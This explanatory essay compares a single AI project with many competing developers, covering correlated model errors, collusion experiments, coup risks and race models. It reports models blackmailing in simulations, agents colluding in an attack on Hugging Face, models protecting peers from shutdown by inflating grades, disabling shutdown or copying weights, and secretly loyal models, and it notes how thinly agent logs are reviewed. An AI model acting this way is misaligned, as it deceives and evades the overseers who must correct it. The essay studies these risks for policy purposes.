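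*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs were different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. If this trend continues, more powerful AI systems will be less independent of one another.

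Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct. Still, an applicant misjudged by one employer's model couldn't count on the other 19 employers to assess them fairly.

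Models might pick the same wrong answer simply because it looks the most plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same answer. Across 38 models and ten families of benchmarks, it still found more agreement than chance would produce.

They then asked whether some pairs of models fail more independently than others. They measured how different two models are by compressing their written answers together. If the combined file is not much larger than one file alone, the models share many patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failures and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Variety therefore seems to help, but models built by different companies may still be similar.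 The association was modest, and on six of the ten benchmark families it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Long before there were language models, software engineers tried to make systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them are wrong falls exponentially as their number grows. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures were independent and found that separately written programs failed together much more often than independence predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written by five coding agents using 23 different models, and again found many shared failures. Even so, several versions can be more reliable than one when they are only partly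 independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton that found useful gains in practice.

Wrong answers and faulty programs are only indirect evidence about alignment, because a model can fail an exam without having dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, gives more direct evidence. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated workplaces where harmful acts, such as blackmail, would help them reach their goals. Models from every kind of developer sometimes committed such acts, and Anthropic concluded that the cause was unlikely to be a quirk of any one company's methods. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options, so the results don't show how often this behaviour would occur in normal use. But they do suggest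 that when one developer's model is dangerous, its competitors' models may be dangerous for the same reasons.

### Would dangerous AIs work together?

Misaligned systems would be a greater threat if they cooperated than if they obstructed each other. The risk would also be greater if the systems that people rely on as guards hid misbehavior by the systems they monitor.

The best-documented case of AI agents cooperating against their instructions is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. *The Hugging Face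 attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, says that about 1,200 agents were meant to be isolated from one another and that 700 of them took part. OpenAI was able to redact the report, but the investigators say that they marked in the text every redaction important to their conclusions.

A developer that runs 1,200 agents separately therefore can't assume they will act independently. The other 500 didn't join the attack, but that doesn't mean they tried to stop it. Because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, the incident doesn't show whether systems from rival developers would cooperate as readily.

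Two experiments from 2026 studied collusion under more controlled conditions. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had language models play four-player games, including a card game based on bluffing. They offered a player either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair, and described the offer as unfair to everyone else. Players could refuse without penalty, but ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

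The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer. When the researchers described the same tools in neutral language, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also accepted the neutral version. So a model that refuses something labelled unfair may still accept it when it is described neutrally.

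The partner had to agree as well, and one result favoured diversity. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude as its partner for the secret hints, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to a working alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred GPT-4.1 and formed an alliance 97% of the time. A single reluctant model in a mixed group can prevent a lot of collusion if the others need its help, but not much if they can choose another partner.

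These were games, and a model that takes an advantage in a game might not do so in a hospital. When the researchers stopped telling the models to maximise their score, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. They also tested what happened after an alliance formed, but only with four small open-weight models. In those games the allies gained at the other players' expense.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring patients between hospitals. They gave two agents in each team a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to its teammates than it had without the channel. This is weak evidence, because even if the channel had no effect, random variation would produce such a gain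 in about half of the models. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own joint interest, the number rose to 15.

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about collusion between different developers' systems. It is more useful on prevention, since auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion. Pairs that included the agent in charge of a hospital's resources were the most effective at achieving their goals, so there is reason to monitor such agents more closely than others.

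A guard could also fail by being too lenient. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that could lead to another AI being shut down, such as grading its work against a minimum standard. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all of them sometimes did. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its parameters to another server.

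Models that protect other AIs may be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models and then replaced the other AI with a human employee who might be fired. The models protected the human about as much. Such reluctance is less sinister than loyalty to other AIs, but it would have the same result if one AI had to report another that it had worked with for months.

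Developers can reduce these problems by choosing guards that have little in common with the systems they watch. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates the less accurate ones, especially those from its own company, because it shares their mistakes. A guard from a different developer would be better, and one that works on different principles would be better still. A company that monitored its AI only with copies of the same AI would gain very little protection.

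### Wars between AIs

AIs that don't collude may fight, and people could suffer even if none of the AIs meant them harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity in such a conflict to a civilian casualty. An AI might destroy power grids to cut off a rival's data centres, leaving millions of people without heat or water. Aligned AIs could also cause such damage if they had to fight to protect people.

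A singleton poses a one-time risk of misalignment, while a plural world risks war every year. Suppose all the AIs in a plural world are well behaved at first, but each year there is a 1% chance of a war that humanity would not survive. After about ten years, the accumulated risk exceeds the risk from a single AI that is 90% likely to be aligned. If the single AI is only 10% likely to be aligned, the plural world's accumulated risk stays lower for about 230 years.

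This comparison depends heavily on the annual risk, which nobody knows. At 0.1% a year, the ten years become a little over a hundred. The risk might also fall over time if AIs learned to make agreements and check that others kept them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for a plural world depends on lasting conflict being rare, but they don't estimate how rare it would be.

### When people are the danger

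An aligned AI can still be dangerous if it does what a malicious person asks. If one user in a million both wanted to cause a catastrophe and could do so with AI, a service with a million users would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person, and a service with a hundred million users almost certainly would. Reducing the number of AI developers from ten to one would hardly change this risk. It depends mainly on how many people have access, what the AI refuses to do, and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

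Bostrom gave this concern its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Nuclear bombs happen to be difficult to build, but nobody knew that before the research was done.

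Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing acts that almost everybody opposes, no global authority can solve coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that this is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

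If the hypothesis is true, a plural world could survive only with very effective policing, and perhaps some form of global government. Bostrom discusses constant surveillance of everyone as one way to achieve this, and acknowledges how easily a tyrant could abuse it. The hypothesis is therefore an argument for something like a singleton in his broad sense, a world order able to prevent certain acts everywhere, but not for a single AI or a single developer. States could in principle jointly ban a dangerous kind of experiment and enforce the ban while many companies continued to build AI.

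Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes to avoid that choice. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed a programme called d/acc, where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and *acc* stands for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as secure software, early detection of epidemics and cleaner indoor air. If defence is easy enough, he argues, many people can hold powerful tools without a strong authority watching over them. Buterin made his name and fortune in decentralised technology, so his preference is unsurprising, but his argument can be judged by whether the defences work.

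He doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered an emergency brake that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. The approval would apply to all chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour one company or country. Building this would take a lot of international coordination, which suggests that even a committed advocate of decentralisation sees a need for some central control.

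The case for open-weight models resembles the case for d/acc. A hospital or a small country can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it to its own defences and keep using it whatever a foreign company or government decides. Independent researchers can examine it for flaws. But attackers get the same benefits, and they can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The developer can't withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous use.

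As a partial compromise, a developer can give defenders early access to a closed model before attackers can download anything comparable. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so this helps only if the defenders can finish their work in that time.

### Offence and defence in software and biology

The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. A world with many AI systems can tolerate a few dangerous systems or people when defence is easy, but even one may be too many when attack is easy. The balance differs between technologies, and AI can shift it in either direction.

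In software, attackers have the advantage until defenders have fixed nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this point from a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose an attacker finds ten of a program's flaws at random and needs only one that the defenders have not fixed. If the defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws, the attack succeeds 65% of the time. The success rate falls to about 10% when they have fixed 99%, and to 1% when they have fixed 99.9%.

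AI can make such a thorough search affordable, as GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox suggest. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, so nobody knows where Firefox falls on this scale. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it, which may take years on old hospital equipment or factory machinery. Meanwhile, developers keep adding code with new flaws. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can already break into a real company's systems, even one with plenty of technical expertise.

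Shared blind spots could also weaken defence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers companies that use related AI models to write, review and test software. If the models overlook the same kinds of flaw, the one writing the software will introduce a flaw that the reviewing model misses and the testing model doesn't check for. An attacker using a different model might find it at once. Defenders therefore have good reason to use models from several developers, which is one of the more practical arguments for keeping several developers in business.

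Defending against an attack looks harder in biology than in software. A programmer can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but vaccines take much longer to develop and deliver. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccines were approved that December. This was very fast by historical standards, but by then more than a million people had died and most of the world was still waiting for a dose. Attacking can also be much cheaper than defending. In 2018 researchers in Canada reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post, at a cost of about $100,000.

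That team consisted of experienced virologists, and the need for such practical skill has probably protected people so far. It is unclear how much of that skill AI can supply. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had not shown that the model would give that much help. Direct evidence is hard to get, because researchers can test whether AI helps a novice with harmless laboratory tasks but can't ask anyone to make and release a pathogen.

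Better defences against disease are possible, and several work against any pathogen. Ventilation, air filters and good masks would slow the spread of a new virus, and testing waste water could reveal an outbreak earlier. But most of these take years to install, far longer than the four months between a closed model and an open one. Companies that make DNA to order can act sooner by screening orders for dangerous sequences. This protects people only if nearly all companies do it, because a buyer refused by nine suppliers can go to a tenth.

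## Do many developers protect people against a seizure of power?

An AI that does exactly what its owners want can still endanger everyone else if its owners want to rule. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Heads of state, military officials and the executives of AI companies would be best placed to try. Forethought considers the risk much higher if only one project builds frontier AI, but still serious if several companies do.

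The argument concerns AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and can outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Such AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has limited rulers. Its developers could give it hidden loyalties, or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves. Rival developers could obstruct all three, but some much more easily than others.

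### When soldiers and officials can no longer refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped force Nixon to resign within a year.

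Plotters also need people to keep quiet. If a plot requires 100 people and each has a 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If software that cannot expose the plot replaces 99 of them, the chance rises to 97%.

An army of obedient robots could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Leaders also have everyday reasons to want loyal subordinates, and in a war or other emergency few people would have time to object.

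Having several developers could make a seizure of power harder. If the army bought robots from all of them, one company's robots might refuse an order that another's obeyed. Forethought also wants to divide command, so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup.

The threat here comes from the customer, and a head of state can demand the same obedience from every AI company. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only 33%. Competition therefore makes a seizure of power easier when the head of state needs only one company to comply, though it still protects people when one honest company is enough to raise the alarm.

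Dividing the armed forces is also an imperfect defence. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the regular army with separate guards and militias, but that this arrangement can provoke new attempts and make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. An army with robots from several manufacturers under rival commanders might have the same problem.

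### Secret loyalties

Legislators and journalists can object to a model's loyalty only if they know about it, as they would with a robot that openly put the president above the law. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without telling its users or auditors. A narrow loyalty makes the model take one fixed action in response to one signal. A broad loyalty would be much more dangerous, because the model would look for opportunities to serve that party in everything it did and choose its own methods.

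Forethought is most worried about a chief executive of a leading AI company who has replaced the staff with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation then does the same to the next, and eventually the military buys AI descended from these systems. Only the first step requires an instruction from a person, and no one else needs to know about the secret loyalty.

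So far researchers have demonstrated only narrow secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that it is already possible to train these into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only question the model miss them. Whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty is an open question.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* also describes an apparent accident. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. People outside the company noticed it within days, which is mildly reassuring, but the behaviour was not hidden.

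Competing developers are more useful against secret loyalties in AI than against a president who openly demands obedience. An auditor can check one company's AI with a rival's, which is unlikely to have the same loyalty. Models of similar ability from different companies could also monitor one another in the army or the civil service. The research agenda therefore advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer of the system being tested.

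Auditors also get several chances to find a plot that runs through several generations of AI. If each audit has an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the loyalty will survive five audits only 17% of the time. If every audit has the same blind spot, it may survive nearly 70% of the time. Using tools from different developers should make the audits less alike, though models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

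Having many developers could still fail to protect people. A rival that has fallen far behind may be unable to recognise what the leader's AI has hidden. A thorough audit may also require the model's training data and code, which a company will be especially reluctant to show when it has competitors. Independent auditors bound to secrecy could reduce that problem. Counting suppliers can also overstate the protection, because if five weapons manufacturers all design their robots with one developer's AI, that developer may be able to compromise all five.

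### Exclusive access to the best systems

A few people might not need anyone else's robots if they alone could use the most capable AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A head of state could use such a workforce to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. A company executive could use it to hack into military robots or to build new ones.

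In the most extreme scenario, an AI company automates its own research, then replaces its employees and builds a large network of factories. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the factories make an army of small drones. Until now, raising a private army has taken so many people and so much time that the authorities would have noticed.

Rivals matter most in this scenario because it depends on one company having a near-monopoly on AI. A competitor with similar systems could explain to the government what the drones were for and help it defend itself. Competition also gives each company a reason to sell its best AI instead of keeping it to itself, since customers could otherwise buy from a rival.

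That reason weakens as AI becomes more valuable inside the company. A model that speeds up research may be worth more as a secret than as a product, especially if the customers include competitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes how extensive internal use has become. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The companies acknowledge that these internal agents are the real frontier of what AI can do.

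Outsiders know little about the gap between the AI systems companies use internally and the ones they sell. Companies disclose information about internal use voluntarily and irregularly, and each chooses its own measures. Competitors may therefore be unable to tell when one company has taken a large lead.

People inside the companies see only a little more. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry that misaligned agents could exploit how little staff read. An executive with perfectly obedient agents could too, because hardly any colleagues would see what the agents were doing.

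Hacking shows how companies already divide access, since only approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber or Claude Mythos 5.2. The public at least knows that these models exist. Forethought itself recommends limits of this sort, since giving everyone the best hacking tools would help criminals, but it would share different abilities with different groups:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
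| Political strategy, persuasion and forecasting | The public where possible; otherwise company staff, auditors, all the main political parties and trusted foreign governments |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it; later, more people |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and government testing institutes |
| Weapons research | Few users, under the supervision of several government bodies |

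A restricted list prevents a coup only if it includes people who would resist one another. A company's list of paying security customers may include such people, but only by accident. Two companies with separate lists are safer than one, because if someone at the first company tried to hack the army's systems, the army could use the second company's tools to defend itself.

However, each company's executives can presumably use versions of its AI that outsiders can't. Five companies therefore mean five small groups that might be tempted to seize power, each with a smaller advantage over everyone else. Having five is probably still safer than having one, because a company would need an enormous advantage to stage a coup, but not if one of them gets far ahead.

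### Several companies under one government

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how rival suppliers behave when one of them refuses a government's request. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Claude was then the only AI cleared to handle classified information. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

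TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over "supply chain risk" designation* reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and that OpenAI extended its own. OpenAI then quickly backed away from wording allowing the uses Anthropic had refused, and its head of robotics resigned over the deal. BGR reports that employees across the industry lobbied for Anthropic while executives tried to win its business.

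So the Pentagon could replace a supplier that refused, which is consistent with the arithmetic about five companies. Competition was still useful because it let the public and OpenAI's own staff compare OpenAI's contract with Anthropic's refusal. A single supplier could have bargained harder, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take it over.

The courts offered the most effective resistance, but with only partial success. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The rulings concern different statutes, and the August order still stood at the time of the September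 ruling, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

The statute in the September case is broader. It covers anyone able to deny or disrupt a system's operation, so the majority needed to find only that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it, not that Anthropic meant any harm.

Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments an especially promising way to prevent coups, but the ruling allows the Pentagon to treat some contractual limits as grounds for excluding a supplier. The ruling leaves more room for a model that refuses only illegal orders. But someone has to judge whether an order is legal, and officials may distrust a model that makes that judgment itself.

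*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation in Homeland Security Newswire, argues instead that protection from surveillance should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. The foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, wants Congress to write the limits into law. A statute would bind every supplier and customer, which competition between suppliers can't do.

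American developers all answer to one government, which has already limited the release of some of their models. They are therefore a better check on each other's executives than on a president. Foreign developers are more independent of the US government, but they answer to their own governments. If a head of state tries to seize power, the number of countries with advanced AI probably matters more than the number of companies.

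### The argument from history

Naam's preference for a plural world relies on the claim that overly concentrated power caused some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century. There is a lot of evidence for this. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people. Officials were afraid to report bad harvests, and China had no opposition party or free press to report them instead. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine.

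The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. He found that the killing was worst where governments had the most power. Other scholars consider his figures too high, but half his total would still be about twice the number of battle deaths.

Plural orders have a bad record too. The First World War began among several great powers of roughly similar strength and killed about nine million soldiers and millions of civilians. It also helped bring some of the century's worst dictatorships to power, first the Bolsheviks and later the Nazis. In the war that began in Congo in 1998, several foreign armies and many militias fought, and none gained control. Estimates of the deaths, mostly from hunger and disease, run from under a million to more than five million.

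Checks on power tend to protect those who have a share of it. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule. The British government answered to a parliament that Bengalis didn't elect. Even after independence, when Indians could vote, India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's. Amartya Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that this difference led to more deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. If three AI companies held one another in check, the companies themselves might benefit most.

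The Second World War supports both sides of this question. A dictator started it in Europe, and he lost only because other strong countries existed. If Germany had been a singleton, nobody could have defeated it. But defeating him took a war that killed tens of millions of people, and another one with nuclear weapons could be much worse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how close such a war came in October 1962. US warships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. The danger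 came from rivalry between two powers, which a singleton would not have had. But an automated submarine might not have allowed one man to refuse the launch, as Arkhipov did.

History therefore gives good reason to fear rulers whom nobody at home can restrain. It is weaker evidence about a singleton, because no one has ever ruled the whole world, and weaker still about how many AI developers there should be. The countries that avoided the worst disasters had several centres of power, but they also had elections, courts and a free press, which competing companies can't replace.

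### Would one ruler's mistakes be permanent?

Dictatorships have always ended, or at least changed. The Soviet Union became less murderous after Stalin died in 1953, and China changed its economic course within a few years of Mao's death. Other regimes fell to revolts, quarrels within the ruling group or foreign armies. Forethought argues that AI could prevent such changes. A ruler could replace even close allies with AI, put down a revolt without soldiers who might change sides, and leave behind systems that kept pursuing the same goals. If the country was far ahead in AI, no foreign army could intervene.

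Lock-in takes more than a successful coup, because the loss of power must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a loss of human power as permanent only if people have no realistic means of reversing it. They may still have such means if they can replace the systems they depend on and revise the decisions that gave those systems authority. Rival developers provide replacements, and a dictator's opponents can organise abroad. A coup in one of several equally powerful countries would be terrible for its people but probably not permanent.

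Even a well-meaning ruler would lock in mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need different "experiments of living" to discover which ways of life are good. Governments also learn from one another's experiments. After New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, other countries could see that none of the predicted disasters followed. If a world ruler in 1700 had made the moral opinions of the time permanent, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

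A sole AI project whose AI supplied its labour, income and defence would also have no need to satisfy anyone else. By contrast, a company with competitors has to please customers who could leave, and an ordinary government needs taxpayers, workers and allies. The project's leaders might listen to other people out of kindness, but they would face no consequences if they stopped. They would probably also hear less criticism, since few people would gain by offering it. Two or three competing projects would restore some of this pressure, although companies respond most to the customers with the most money.

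Diversity can preserve bad practices as well as good ones. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it used its dominance at sea to suppress other countries' slave trades. The trade might have lasted longer if other navies had been as strong as Britain's. Someone who is confident that a practice is wrong therefore has a reason to want a power strong enough to end it everywhere, but almost every ruler has had that kind of confidence.

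### Could a singleton have good institutions?

People are seldom safer in a country with several competing armies. Well-governed countries usually have one army and divide control over it among elected leaders, legislatures and courts. A singleton could divide control in the same way on a larger scale, as Bostrom's democratic world republic would. Supporters of a single national AI project hope to build similar checks into it.

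Such a singleton could also allow experiments. In 1978, farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's land. The harvest rose sharply, and the authorities let the practice spread, although China was a one-party state. But Mao had died two years earlier, which mattered a great deal because an experiment under one ruler lasts only as long as that ruler tolerates it.

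Institutions have also relied on people who refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace those people. It might even do their job better, since a machine trained to obey the law need not fear for its career or its family. But Forethought can't find a safe way to decide what the law means when people disagree:

- If the AI follows the intentions of those who wrote its rules, the authors gain too much power.
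- If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have this power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a ruling that made the judges dictators.
- If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole that nobody intended.

Forethought recommends testing AI on a very wide range of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on it, and accepts that testers will miss some. With several developers, people could compare their AIs' answers and change suppliers when one answered badly. A singleton could run the same tests, but if its AI later sided with the wrong people, there might be nobody left with the power to correct it.

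## Would one supervised project be safer than several competing ones?

Some people would accept the risk that a single AI project ends up under a dictator's control, because they think a race between developers is more dangerous. They want governments to merge the leading companies or let one project go ahead under close supervision. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.

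A company with close competitors has reason to release a system before fully understanding it, whereas a single project would have no domestic rival to beat. There would also be only one set of models to protect from theft, and a government could guard them with its best security. The project's nearest competitor would be further behind, so it could slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when time for safety work would be most valuable.

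A merger between leading developers might give them more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is seven weeks ahead of its closest American rival and four months ahead of the best foreign developer. On its own, it can spend seven weeks on extra safety work before the American rival catches up. If the two companies merged, they could spend four months, and perhaps more if pooling their chips made them faster. But a foreign rival could erase that lead by stealing the merged project's model, so the benefit depends on good security.

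A longer lead gives a project more time to work on safety, but it also makes attacking a rival easier. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, lengthening the lag from seven weeks to four months gives the leader more time to disable its follower, which makes a unipolar outcome more likely. The case for a single project depends on whether the people running it would use the lead to work on safety, and on how much harm racing does.

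### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the argument about racing, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

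A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is small, even a weak team can win by skipping them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. This is easiest to work out when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

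In that case every team chooses the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

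*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each of which can gain speed by skipping safety precautions. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the level of precaution depends on how much capability matters to winning, relative to skipping precautions, divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity between them. If the result is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by gambling. Enmity also adds danger, because it makes each team more anxious not to lose.

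A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, also capped at 1. This formalizes the claim that a lead lets a team be safer. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3, and halving the enmity doubles that to 0.6.

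The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

For example, five hostile teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of 2/5, so the risk is 60%. Merging five teams into two lowers the risk in every row, and so does halving the enmity, which governments might achieve without merging any teams.

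Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Which of the other two rows is riskier depends on *μ* and *e*. If both are 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and 67% when they know each other's. More competitors can lower the risk. If *μ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with four, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

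In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. This result assumes that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, a single project could take every known precaution and still fail. The model also treats the winner's success as a good outcome, however the winner uses its AI. It includes the harm from a coup only as the losers' enmity, and people outside the teams have no say. So the model gives a reason to worry about racing, but it can't show that one project would be safer overall.

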